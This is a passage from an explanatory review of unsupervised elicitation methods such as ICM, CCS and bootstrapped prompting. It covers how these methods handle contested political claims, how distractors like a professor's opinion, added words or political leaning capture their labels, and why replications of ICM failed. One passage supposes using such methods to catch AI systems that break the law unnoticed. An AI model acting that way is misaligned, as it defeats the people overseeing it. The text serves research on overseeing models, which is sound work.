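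Another control would supply a few correct labels and leave the prompt unchanged. The researchers would have to hold these labels fixed, because ICM can otherwise change them during the search. Eight labels would probably rule out poetic quality, since a feature unrelated to the sun has only a 1 in 256 chance of matching all eight. But among a thousand unrelated features, each of which could map to the labels in either direction, about eight would match by chance. The sun rule would still have to be more natural to the model than those.

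Wen and colleagues describe neither control in their account of the test, and no later study appears to have run them on these poems. In the online discussion of their work, one commenter asked whether a few labels could take the method beyond what the model learned in pretraining. The reply addressed only the commenter's other point, about confidence.

The closest evidence comes from Mahbub and colleagues. One of their datasets contains pairs of chatbot replies, with a prompt that names the user's preferred style. ICM's labels agreed with the reference labels on 86% of pairs for an empathetic, coaching style, 81% for step-by-step instructions, 69% for short factual answers and 58% for a scholarly, nuanced style. ICM can therefore follow a named preference, but better for some styles than others. Every test condition kept the style in the prompt, so the results do not show how much naming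 it helped. These styles are also closer to common ideas of a good reply than including the sun is to common ideas of a good poem.

Mahbub and colleagues also fixed a few human answers and had ICM fill in the rest, but for national populations whose views the model predicted poorly. Their experiment therefore tests weak representation, which the sun poems do not. For individual tastes, *PerSPL* (2026) presents a way to turn a shared pool of unlabelled replies into training data for each user, but the method still needs some labels from that user.

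### Mathematics mixed with politics

Canavan and colleagues wanted to know whether a method can detect when it should not give a firm answer. They had in mind question sets that include some questions too difficult or ambiguous for the model, such as open-ended conceptual research questions. They used political value claims as a stand-in for these.

Half of their dataset consists of solutions to GSM8K math problems. Language models wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The other half comes from a public collection of statements typical of American liberals or conservatives. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI chat model, wrote a question for each statement, such as "How should the right to bear arms be treated under the law?" It also edited the answers to contain only claims that nobody can objectively mark right or wrong. Both halves then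 had the same format, a question followed by a claim.

Each method gave every claim a truth score. For the prompting methods, the score is the log probability of "True" minus the log probability of "False". If Llama 3.1 70B gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" a probability of 0.1, the score is ln 6, or about 1.8. The probes compute the score from the model's activations. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect solutions very low scores, and political claims something in between.

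Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapped few-shot prompting instead of ICM, citing Shrivastava and colleagues, who found that it produces labels of similar accuracy with much less computation. The two methods may still behave differently on questions without a correct answer, because that finding is only about accuracy. Canavan and colleagues also tested CCS and several other probes. Some of these used easy-to-hard generalisation, in which a probe is trained on an easy task with known answers in the hope that it will also work on harder tasks. The easy task here consisted of true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger.

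### Two measurements

The researchers measured performance on the mathematics with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. If two correct solutions score 4 and 1, and two incorrect ones score 2 and −3, the correct solution scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

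AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a method multiplied all its scores by ten, its AUROC would stay the same, so a separate measure of confidence is necessary. Canavan and colleagues compare how widely the scores spread on the two kinds of claim. Let G be the scores on GSM8K and P the scores on the political claims, with averages μ_G and μ_P. Then

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

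Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The denominator is the variance of a mixture that draws equally from both groups. The measure is 100% only if every political claim receives the average mathematics score, and 50% if the two groups have the same distribution.

Suppose a method scores every correct solution 4 and every incorrect one −4. The AUROC is then 1, μ_G is 0 and Var(G) is 16, whatever scores the method gives the political claims.

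| Scores on the political claims | Calculation | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Half 1, half −1 | 8 / (8 + 0.5 + 0) | 94% |
| Half 4, half −4 | 8 / (8 + 8 + 0) | 50% |
| Half 6, half −6 | 8 / (8 + 18 + 0) | 31% |
| Half 11, half 13 | 8 / (8 + 0.5 + 36) | 18% |
| All 4 | 8 / (8 + 0 + 4) | 67% |

In the first row, the method has almost no confidence in either label for political claims. In the next two, its confidence is at least as high on politics as on mathematics. In the fourth row, the political scores are close together but far from the mathematical ones, which suggests that the method is detecting the subject of the text. The last row shows a weakness of the measure, because the method labels every political claim true, with the same confidence as for a correct solution, and still gets 67%.

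### What the methods did

Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. If the political and mathematical scores have the same average, a value of 60% means that the standard deviation of the political scores is 82% as large as that of the mathematical scores. Even the best of these methods was therefore far from undecided on the political examples, unless its low value came from a difference between the averages. The weakness in the last row of the table can't explain these low values, because it can only make a method look better than it is.

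The AUROC figures for the unsupervised probes are also somewhat inflated. Like Burns and colleagues, the researchers scored each probe in both directions and kept the better result, and picking the better direction requires the correct answers.

The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly separated mathematics from politics. This fits the theorem by Farquhar and colleagues, because whether a text is about mathematics is a yes-or-no feature and can satisfy the CCS loss as well as truth does. One of the ensembles, which combine many probes, did not rank the mathematical solutions well enough. Bootstrapped prompting ranked them well but was overconfident about politics. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues report in a LessWrong post about the experiment that this method classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

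A feedback loop probably explains that last outcome. If the model leans slightly towards liberal answers in the first round, more liberal answers are labelled "True" in the next prompt's examples. The model continues the pattern, and the lean grows until the model treats "correct" as meaning "liberal". A model that leaned the other way could produce the opposite labels, which would be just as consistent.

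Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of text differ greatly and that the mixture is unrealistic. A worked solution full of numbers looks nothing like an argument for gun rights, so a method can tell them apart without detecting whether either has a correct answer. Their supervised comparison is hard to interpret for the same reason. They trained one probe with correct labels for the mathematics and a target of 0.5 for the political claims, and it separated the two as intended, but it could have simply learned to give political text a score near 0.5. A stricter test would use settled and contested claims about the same subject, such as "The top rate of income tax rose last year" and "The top rate of income tax should rise".

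### Why these methods favour firm answers

Some of this overconfidence comes from the objectives the methods optimise. The confidence term in the CCS loss penalises probabilities near 0.5, so it pushes the probe's output towards 0 or 1 even when the claim is contested.

ICM's score has the same tendency, because it favours labels the model can predict from one another. Labels that follow a party line should therefore outscore labels that reflect no view, although nobody seems to have tested ICM on this mixture. ICM also has only two labels, so it cannot mark a claim as undecided.

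This account doesn't cover easy-to-hard probes, which have no term that penalises indecision but also stayed below 60%. Their training examples may explain this, because a comparison of two numbers is always true or false, so the probes are never trained on a case where they should be undecided.

Rescaling the scores afterwards would not help. In the discussion of ICM, the commenter who raised the issue of confidence suggested temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's raw scores by one constant. This can correct a method that is too confident about everything, but it changes every term in the relative-confidence formula by the same factor, so the result stays the same. To do better, a method has to treat contested claims differently from settled ones.

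### What to return for a contested claim

Canavan and colleagues want middling scores for value claims, but a middling score can have several causes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that a probe may return 0.5 because the model is uncertain or because the probe can't read the model's activations properly, and one can't tell which from the score alone. A value claim might also score near 0.5 because the model has learned a great deal about both sides.

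Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose a third category, "neither", for claims where the model has too little support for both the claim and its negation. They train three probes to detect true, false and "neither" statements, and combine the results into three probabilities. Conformal prediction then uses labelled examples to turn these probabilities into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A set with more than one answer signals uncertainty. They report that the 16 models they tested represent "neither" separately from true and false.

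This would let a method abstain, but the approach needs labels, so it is not unsupervised. The evidence for it also comes from "neither" statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," rather than from disputed claims. A model has read nothing for or against the statement about Staakess, but it has read thousands of arguments on both sides of gun control. If a claim needs 70% support to count as true or false, the invented city and an evenly disputed policy both end up as "neither" despite this difference.

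Abstaining also requires a rule about which claims are contested. Lack of agreement is a better criterion than being a value claim, which is too broad. "Slavery is wrong" is a value claim, but few people would want a method to return 0.5 for it or decline to answer, and many philosophers think such claims can be true. The political statements in this experiment meet both criteria, so the finding of overconfidence doesn't depend on which one is used.

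A method could also abstain by passing its least certain cases to a person. Mahbub and colleagues did this with ICM, measuring certainty by the probability of each label given the others. For Nigeria, accuracy on new survey questions was 70% when people answered the questions ICM was least certain about, and 42% when they answered randomly chosen ones. But this works only if difficult cases receive low certainty scores. Bootstrapped prompting gave high confidence to its liberal labels, so it would probably have referred few of them to a person.

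When a person will read the output, the most useful answer is usually a description of the disagreement, because "most Democrats agree and most Republicans don't" is more informative than 0.5. Methods that only label claims true or false can still produce such descriptions if someone rewords the claims. In the discussion of Wen and colleagues' work, someone suggested doing this for forecasts by asking whether "the probability of X happening is between 0.4 and 0.5" is true. The same approach should work for opinions. "Between 40% and 60% of Americans support stricter gun laws" is either true or false, even though people disagree about the policy.

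## Stress tests with a more prominent competing feature

The political value claims have no correct answers for any method to find. Film reviews, sums and factual statements do have correct answers, but even when a prompt explicitly requests them, a more prominent competing feature may determine the labels.

### Added words and a stated opinion

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with IMDb film reviews. Each prompt gave a review and ended with "Between positive and negative, the sentiment of this example is", followed by "positive" in one version and "negative" in the other, which produced the pairs of texts that CCS needs. They then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The added word was unrelated to the review, so labels that followed the word would match the sentiment only half the time. They could therefore score each probe against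 both the sentiment and the word to see which one it detected.

The researchers took activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, and fitted each kind of probe from 50 random starting points. Besides CCS, they tried two standard techniques that ignore consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the activations vary most, and k-means sorts them into clusters. All three methods classified the original reviews well. When the prompts ended in "Banana" or "Shed", their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead. The CCS probes differed only in their starting values, but they split into two groups, and a substantial number matched the added word on every review.

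It isn't obvious how a CCS probe can do this. Both texts in a pair end with the same word, yet the probe has to give them opposite answers. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* offers an explanation, which assumes that models also represent combinations of features. One such combination might take these values:

| End of the text | Value |
|---|---|
| positive. Banana | +1 |
| negative. Banana | −1 |
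| positive. Shed | −1 |
| negative. Shed | +1 |

A probe that reads this value gives opposite answers to the two texts in every pair, as the CCS loss requires. It calls every Banana review positive and every Shed review negative. CCS first subtracts the average of the "positive" texts and the average of the "negative" texts, but this doesn't remove the value, because it already averages zero in each group.

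Farquhar and colleagues thought a real dataset was unlikely to contain anything as artificial as the added words, so they next inserted an opinion. The prompt described a fictional Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, randomly chosen as positive or negative. The probes mostly recovered Alice's opinion. A single mention was enough for Chinchilla and Google's T5-11B, but a version of T5 trained to follow instructions needed several. The researchers admit that the probes may have been detecting whether the word in Alice's verdict matched the word at the end of the text, a combination of the same kind as in the table, rather than her opinion.

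In a third experiment, Alice never gave her opinion on the passage being classified. The task was to choose the passage's topic, and the worked examples in the prompt showed Alice, an anti-capitalist, giving a wrong answer whenever the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly chose the right topic. This result is harder to interpret than the others because the text ended with what "Alice says", so a probe that gave her wrong answer was arguably right about that statement.

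### A repetition with other models

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues repeated these experiments in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. The figures below are average accuracies in classifying the sentiment of the modified reviews, using Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Added words | Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on correct labels | 94% | 85% |
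| PCA | 51% | 68% |
| PCA with cluster normalisation | 81% | 69% |
| CCS | 53% | 56% |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 77% | 77% |

The top row shows that the sentiment was still easy to read from the activations, so missing information can't explain why PCA and CCS failed on the added words. In the experiment with Alice, CCS accuracy fell almost to chance, but only a few of its probes tracked her opinion. Evidently, a competing feature can make labels inaccurate even when they don't match that feature. Alice's opinion affected the probes more often in the other models, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. The result with the anti-capitalist Alice did not replicate on any of the three models the researchers tried, and accuracy was high on all of them.

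The paper proposes cluster normalisation as a remedy. It averages the activations of the two texts in each pair, groups similar averages together, and then applies the usual normalisation within each group. If one group contains only Banana reviews, every "positive" text in it has the value +1 in the earlier table, and subtracting the group's average removes that value. The method relies on the competing feature separating the examples into distinct groups. When Canavan and colleagues tried it on mathematics problems with a professor's opinion added, it did not appreciably improve either CCS or PCA. The professor named a different number in each problem, so there may have been no clear groups to find.

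### Mathematics, politics and online comments

Canavan and colleagues wanted competing features closer to those in real data. They tested the same methods as on the value claims, but with the base model Llama 3.1 8B. For GSM8K, each prompt contained a problem, a correct solution, an incorrect solution, and the claim that the first solution shown was more correct than the second. They then added one of three features, choosing at random which solution it favoured.

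| Feature | What they added | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A remark that a professor gave the same answer as one of the solutions | More than 10 points |
| Punctuation | Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops in one solution | Less than 5 points |
| Tense | One solution rewritten in the past or future tense | Less than 2 points |

These losses understate how often a method followed the added feature, since following it still gives the correct answer half the time. Suppose a method is 80% accurate on the original problems. If it follows the professor on a share s of the problems and works as before on the rest, its accuracy falls by 30s percentage points. A loss of 10 points then means it followed the professor on a third of the problems, and a loss of 2 points means it did so on one problem in fifteen.

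The sycophancy test also differs from the other two because a professor's answer is usually evidence about which solution is correct. Here it was uninformative only because the researchers had assigned it at random, which a method without labels could not learn. Some of the loss may therefore reflect reasonable trust in experts. A prompt that attributed the answer to a horoscope would have been about as noticeable but much less credible, which would have helped separate the effect of trust from the effect of prominence.

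The other two datasets needed no added features. LIAR consists of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each labelled for factual correctness and political stance, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When Canavan and colleagues asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels matched political stance better than correctness. When they asked whether the statement was factually correct, the labels from every method except ensembles of PCA probes still matched political stance better.

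Civil Comments contains readers' comments from news sites, and the prompts asked whether a comment was toxic or sexually explicit. The methods labelled toxicity when asked about it, but when asked about sexual explicitness, every method except bootstrapped few-shot prompting produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. This is a weaker result than the one on LIAR, because methods that matched both about equally well may have mixed the two concepts. The concepts are also closer in meaning, since many readers would call a sexually explicit comment under a news story toxic.

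The researchers also varied the proportion of correct solutions in the GSM8K training data. CCS and PCA probes trained only on incorrect solutions did about as well as those trained on a balanced set, or better. Probes trained only on correct solutions did significantly worse.

### Whether salience explains the failures

LIAR is a good test of relative salience because the statements stay the same while the question changes. The answers to the question about political stance show that the methods can label by stance. If they still label by stance when the prompt is about correctness, naming the wanted concept was not enough to make the model use it. The three GSM8K features allow a similar comparison, since the problems and the question stay the same and only the distracting feature varies.

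However, Canavan and colleagues did not measure salience independently. They hypothesise that a professor's opinion did more damage than a change of tense because it is more salient to the model, and that political leaning is more salient than correctness. The only evidence for either ranking is the result it is meant to explain. Their account describes these results but doesn't predict which feature the labels will follow on a new dataset.

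Another possible explanation for the results on LIAR is that an 8-billion-parameter model may lack the information to tell whether a politician quoted a budget figure correctly, whereas the wording of a statement often reveals its political side. Correctness would then be weakly represented, and an unsupervised method could pick up almost any competing feature instead. Training a probe on the correct labels, as Canavan and colleagues did to establish a ceiling, would help check this, because only the gap between an unsupervised method and that ceiling can be due to a competing feature. Repeating the test on a much larger model would show whether the problem shrinks as the model's knowledge grows.

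An independent measure of salience does exist for probes. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* defines a salient feature as a direction in which the activations have high variance. Let X and Y be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. Normalisation makes both averages zero, so the variance of the difference between them is

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

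where E denotes an average over all the pairs. The first two terms are large when the feature is strong, and the last term adds to the total when the two texts fall on opposite sides of zero. If each pair sits at +2 and −2, in either order, the variance is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16. At +1 and −1 it is only 4, and if both texts share the same position it is 0. High variance therefore goes with confident and opposite answers, which is what the CCS loss rewards.

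This measure doesn't explain PCA's results, because PCA picks the direction of highest variance by definition. Its predictions about CCS could be wrong, and one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments roughly tests them. They added "Banana" and "Shed" to the topic-classification task, where the correct answer varied more in Chinchilla's activations than the added word did. PCA and k-means recovered the topic. Some CCS probes found the topic and others found the word, so variance seems to influence what CCS finds but not fully determine it.

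Farquhar and colleagues also varied the prominence of a feature by having Alice state her opinion between zero and seven times. In the instruction-trained T5 model, the probes switched to her opinion only after enough repetitions. This design let the researchers control prominence rather than infer it from the probes' results, though each repetition also put more pressure on the model to agree with her.

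Salience can change even when nobody adds a competing feature. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues had Mistral-7B judge whether answers were true in a dataset full of common misconceptions. With a plain question, PCA and CCS both reached 66%. When the prompt began with instructions to read each claim literally and avoid common myths, PCA reached 79% and CCS 73%. A probe trained on correct labels scored 81% with either prompt, so the information was equally available under both, but the unsupervised methods found it more easily with the added instructions. The gap between such a probe and an unsupervised method would be a better measure of salience than a failure alone, and researchers could compute it for each concept before testing two concepts against each other.

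### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to recover the wanted concept. They either combined many probes, hoping that at least some had found it, or added labels from the easy task of comparing two numbers.

An ensemble begins with 128 or 256 probes, which are either random directions or the leading PCA components. PCA orders its components by how much the activations vary along them, so a concept that misses first place may still appear further down. In the version that uses no labels, the probes join one at a time:

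1. The new probe labels the training examples.
2. If it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of them, it joins with a weight of 1. Otherwise it joins with a weight of −1, which reverses its answers.
3. After the last probe has joined, the ensemble's score for an example is the weighted sum of all the probes' scores.

Reversing the probes that disagree keeps them from cancelling each other out, but it doesn't make the consensus correct. Random directions tend to pick up whatever varies most in the activations, so if that is political leaning, most of the probes will track political leaning. The researchers also tried rescaling the probes to keep those with a wide range of scores from dominating. This lowered accuracy on the GSM8K problems with a professor's opinion, perhaps because it gave more weight to directions that are mostly noise.

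The other version of the ensemble weights each probe by its AUROC on the number comparisons. It subtracts 0.5 from the AUROC, divides by 0.1, takes the exponential, and scales the weights to add up to 1. Three probes with AUROCs of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 would get weights of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. But with 128 probes, a probe at 0.9 would get only 30% of the total weight if the other 127 were at 0.5.

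A simpler combination trains a single probe on both kinds of data at once, by minimising

a × CCS loss on the unlabelled hard examples + b × error on the labelled easy examples

with a and b as fixed weights. The CCS loss is supposed to find concepts that fit the hard examples, and the easy labels are supposed to exclude those that have nothing to do with truth.

The results on the two datasets with natural competing features were as follows.

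| Method | LIAR, asked about correctness | Civil Comments, asked about sexual explicitness |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | Political leaning | Toxicity, or both about equally |
| Probe trained on easy labels only | Political leaning | Toxicity, or both about equally |
| CCS with easy labels | Political leaning | Toxicity, or both about equally |
| Ensembles of random probes | Political leaning | Toxicity, or both about equally |
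| Ensembles of PCA probes | Avoided political leaning | Toxicity, or both about equally |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompting | Political leaning | Sexual explicitness |

No method passed both tests. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that ensembles help occasionally but not reliably.

The choice of easy task may explain why the extra labels helped so little. A linear probe's score is a sum of contributions from different features. A comparison of two numbers has no political leaning, so a probe can give political leaning any weight without changing its answers on the easy examples. The easy labels therefore don't stop the CCS loss on the political statements from raising that weight. The labelled set would have to include simple political facts, with true and false statements from both sides, to exclude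 political leaning, and choosing those facts requires knowing which feature to exclude. Canavan and colleagues deliberately ruled out such knowledge, because users facing a task beyond human ability may not know which features compete with the truth.

### Failures that nobody sees

The researchers knew that the methods had found political leaning because LIAR includes labels for both leaning and correctness. Someone using unsupervised elicitation in practice would have neither kind of label, and would see only the method's own labels, which would be complete, confident and consistent with each other. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the method had learned to detect something else, the error might stay hidden until it caused a catastrophe. Good results on GSM8K are little evidence that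 a method would avoid this error, because GSM8K in its usual form has no strong competing feature.

A user can run some checks without correct labels. One is to insert a feature, such as the words "Banana" and "Shed", and see whether the labels follow it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend this kind of test for new methods. A user who suspects a particular competing feature can also ask about it directly and compare the answers. On LIAR, the labels for "left-wing" and "factually correct" ought to be unrelated, so a close match or a near-perfect reversal would reveal the problem. Neither check can detect a competing feature that nobody has thought of.

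Checking the elicited labels against a few trusted ones is a more general safeguard. If the elicited labels are right 90% of the time, the chance that they get at least 15 of 20 randomly chosen examples right is about 99%. If they follow an unrelated feature, the chance is 2%. For film reviews or news comments, people can supply 20 trusted labels in a few minutes, so this kind of failure can be detected. The warning fully applies only where people can't supply even that many, which is also where unsupervised elicitation would be most useful.

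### How far the results apply to ICM

Neither group of researchers ran ICM on these tests. Farquhar and colleagues wrote before it existed, and Canavan and colleagues again used bootstrapped few-shot prompting instead. Since ICM and bootstrapped prompting both build on the model's own earlier answers, a feature that produces wrong labels with one could well do so with the other. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that such techniques may fail where some consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong.

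ICM's score does not prevent labels from following political leaning on LIAR. Unrelated political statements seldom contradict one another, so the logical consistency check rarely applies, and mutual predictability should favour labels that follow party lines here too. Labels based on the professor's opinion would also satisfy ICM's rule for comparisons, because the professor favours exactly one of the two solutions.

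The evidence from probes carries over less well to ICM. CCS and PCA work on activations at a single point in the model, while ICM uses the model's own predictions, which may respond more to the wording of the question. Consistent with this, bootstrapped prompting was the only method that followed the question on Civil Comments, although it failed on LIAR. ICM's published results also come mostly from a much larger model, Llama 70B, which is more likely to know whether a political statement is correct. Political leaning would probably mislead ICM when the model knows little about the facts, but these experiments don't show whether it would do so when the model knows them well.

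A direct test would be easy to run because LIAR already has labels for both correctness and political stance. A researcher could compute U(D) for each set of labels under the prompt that asks about correctness. As a hypothetical example, if the model predicted each correctness label with a probability of 0.6 and each stance label with a probability of 0.9, each correctness label would lower the score by about 25 points and each stance label by about 5. The stance labels would then score higher despite representing the wrong concept, and a better search would only make ICM more likely to find them. The comparison would also measure relative salience without relying on a failed search, which none of the experiments on LIAR or Civil Comments has done.

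## Replications and ablations on standard benchmarks

ICM came close to reference labels on GSM8K and TruthfulQA and beat single human annotators on Alpaca. These results would suggest that ICM might also work on weakly represented concepts if it had brought out abilities that the base models barely had. To check whether it did, researchers have ablated the algorithm (removed or degraded parts of it), tried to reproduce it, and tested how well simpler methods perform.

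### Spoiled labels, bad starts and missing rules

Wen and colleagues tested whether base models tolerate wrong labels so well that any labels of similar accuracy would work as well as ICM's. They added random errors to a set of labels until it was exactly as accurate as ICM's, then used each set in many-shot prompts. ICM's labels always gave substantially better results. They suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. Mahbub and colleagues found the same pattern with personas.

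However, the errors in the two sets probably fall on different kinds of cases. A random error can fall on a case that is easy for the model, such as a plainly correct sum marked wrong, while ICM's errors are more likely to fall on difficult cases. A stricter control would place the same number of errors on cases that are difficult for the model. The result also doesn't show that coherent labels can be trusted, because if ICM had converged on the wrong concept, its errors would also be systematic and a model would learn them just as easily.

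Wen and colleagues also varied the eight or so labels that start the search, using TruthfulQA and the smaller Llama 8B. Random starting labels gave about the same average accuracy as correct ones, with slightly more variation between runs. Starting labels that were all wrong caused only a moderate drop, because the search revisits and corrects early labels. This robustness is reassuring for truth, which the model already associates with the prompt. It could be a disadvantage for an unusual preference, because a few correct labels may not be enough to move the model away from its usual idea of, for example, a good poem.

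Removing the logical rules made TruthfulQA results only moderately worse, but on Alpaca the search almost always ended by giving every example the same label. Wen and colleagues observe that removing the rules often leaves the best achievable result unchanged but makes such collapse more likely. They conclude that mutual predictability is the most important part of the score.

Supporting that conclusion also requires the opposite experiment, which would keep the rules and remove the search for mutual predictability. The closest comparison in their paper is with CCS, which relies on logical consistency, but CCS also uses activations instead of predictions, so the two methods differ in more than one way.

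### Rebuilding the gains from simpler parts

Shrivastava and colleagues ran the missing experiment in January 2026. They built several methods that need little compute from the other components of ICM: examples with random labels, bootstrapping, a preference for confident predictions, and enforced consistency. None of the methods optimised mutual predictability directly.

Their bootstrapping began with zero-shot predictions on part of the training set. They put eight of these predictions into each new prompt, labelled more examples, and used the results in longer prompts of up to 128 examples. Each prompt contained equal numbers of "True" and "False" labels. This balance stops the labels from all becoming the same, but it also suits roughly balanced datasets like these.

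For fine-tuning, they labelled 512 training examples, trained the model on them, and used the updated model to label the next 512. They compared the methods by the share of a gap each one recovered:

gap recovered = (method's accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (accuracy with reference labels − baseline accuracy)

The baseline is the untrained model with a zero-shot prompt. The ranges below cover the different benchmarks.

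| Method | Gap recovered by prompting | Gap recovered by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with enforced consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

In the fine-tuning column, the model trained on the predictions it made when given a few randomly labelled examples, not on the random labels themselves.

On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy within 1 point of that achieved with reference labels. On GSM8K, four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by about 10 points, to 61%, and adding more did not help. With reference labels, accuracy kept rising, to about 68% at 16 examples. Random labels therefore achieved roughly 10 of the 17 points gained with reference labels, or 59%. Correct labels evidently helped on GSM8K but made little difference on Alpaca.

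The Alpaca result seems to conflict with the finding by Wen and colleagues that random errors make labels less useful. Prompt length may explain the difference, since Wen and colleagues used about 160 examples for Alpaca. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that random labels have a larger effect as the number of examples grows. A model may infer from a hundred random labels that there is no pattern to learn, whereas one wrong label gives it little evidence of this.

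Bootstrapping closed much of the remaining gap with reference labels. Accuracy on TruthfulQA moved closer with each round, while accuracy on GSM8K took at least two rounds to improve much. Using only the most confident predictions as examples helped on TruthfulQA after one round, but after more rounds it was little better than ordinary bootstrapping.

### What the consistency rules contribute

Enforcing consistency made a surprisingly large difference. Shrivastava and colleagues made zero-shot predictions consistent, then fine-tuned a model on them. The model almost matched one fine-tuned on reference labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA. The method didn't use labelled examples in the prompt or search for mutually predictable labels.

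A simple calculation suggests why it works. For each pair of Alpaca replies, the model scores two claims, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". Suppose d is how strongly the model favours A, and b is a general tendency to answer "True". The scores are then

- A is better than B: d + b
- B is better than A: −d + b

If d is 0.3 and b is 1, the two claims score 1.3 and 0.7, and the model labels both "True". The rule allows only one of them to be true, so the method keeps the one with the higher score. The difference between the scores is 2d, so the comparison removes b, the tendency to answer "True" that hid the model's preference.

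On GSM8K, the method finds the highest-scoring solution to each problem. If that solution scores above zero, the method labels it and any others with the same answer "True", and labels the rest "False". This reduces the effect of a tendency to answer "True", because solutions with a different answer are labelled "False" even if they score above zero. It does not help with a tendency to answer "False", which can push even the best solution below zero, so that the method labels every solution to that problem "False".

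Enforcing consistency can do little for a weak or unspecified concept, because removing b cannot add information that d lacks. In the sun-poem task, comparing the two claims would remove b, the model's tendency to answer "True", but d would still measure the model's own idea of a good poem.

Fabien Roger, one of the researchers behind the follow-up, was at first enthusiastic about combining consistency with mutual predictability. After seeing early results from researchers he was mentoring, he wrote in the online discussion of ICM that he had become more sceptical that mutual predictability was essential to ICM's success. Roger is also listed as an author of the revised ICM paper, which still calls mutual predictability the most important term.

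Evidence from probes supports his doubt. Shrivastava and colleagues tested a probe that looks for mutually predictable labels in a model's activations, and it performed about as well as CCS. They point out that both favour a wide margin between the two groups of activations, so the methods may be doing nearly the same thing.

The results weaken the case for ICM's compute-intensive search on these benchmarks, but mutual predictability may still matter. Bootstrapping chooses each new label based on existing ones, which often makes the labels more predictable from each other even though the method never computes P(D).

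### Larger training sets

The comparisons above used about 2,000 training examples, as Wen and colleagues did. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many, so Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with about 30,000. The extra data raised accuracy by about 10 points with reference labels. The unsupervised methods gained less, in most cases nothing, and some fell to about 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data.

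The collapse happened when the model kept generating new labels during training. Shrivastava and colleagues prevented it by generating all the labels once and keeping them fixed, but the larger set still did not improve the methods based on random-label examples or bootstrapping. They did not test ICM on the larger sets, so it is unknown whether ICM would also fall behind reference labels. Wen and colleagues had expected their method to benefit from more unlabelled data, based on results with training sets of up to 5,000 examples.

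Shrivastava and colleagues think that longer training on correct labels adds new knowledge to the model, whereas training on its own labels mainly brings out knowledge it already has. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found the same limit in reinforcement learning with rewards that a model generates from its own outputs. These rewards reinforce the answers the model already favors, which helps as long as its confident answers tend to be correct. But all the methods in that study eventually collapsed, whatever their settings.

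The earlier percentages measure each method against a model trained on about 2,000 reference labels. That model still had around 10 points to gain on GSM8K and Alpaca from the larger sets, so a method can recover 99% of the gap and still leave room for improvement.

### Trouble reproducing ICM

Shrivastava and colleagues also tried to run ICM itself, using Wen and colleagues' published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had finished a batch of 256 examples. Random guessing on 256 examples would often score that far below 50%, so the final labels were no better than chance. A run on the author-gender task also lost accuracy after a promising start, though much less.

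They confirmed with the original authors that their settings were the same, and other researchers told them of similar problems. They could have reported the peak accuracy, but finding the peak requires correct labels, which a real user of the method would not have.

Whether the score U(D) rose or fell as accuracy dropped would be an important clue to the cause. If it rose, ICM's search was working, but the wrong labels scored higher. That would be the worse result for weak concepts, because even a perfect search would then choose bad labels. If the score fell, the search failed, and better code or settings might fix it.

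However, Wen and colleagues report that one of their co-authors independently replicated the findings with a different codebase and another base model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Mahbub and colleagues also obtained useful labels from ICM on other datasets. The algorithm can therefore work, but the failed runs suggest that its success depends on details that the published code and settings do not fully capture.

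The original team does not appear to have responded publicly. As of June 2026, the first author, Jiaxin Wen, had not addressed the failed runs or Roger's doubt in forum comments, although Wen maintained there that unsupervised elicitation could scale to tasks beyond human ability. The original announcement had no note about reproduction problems either. This silence is weak evidence about who is right, since the researchers had been in contact privately.

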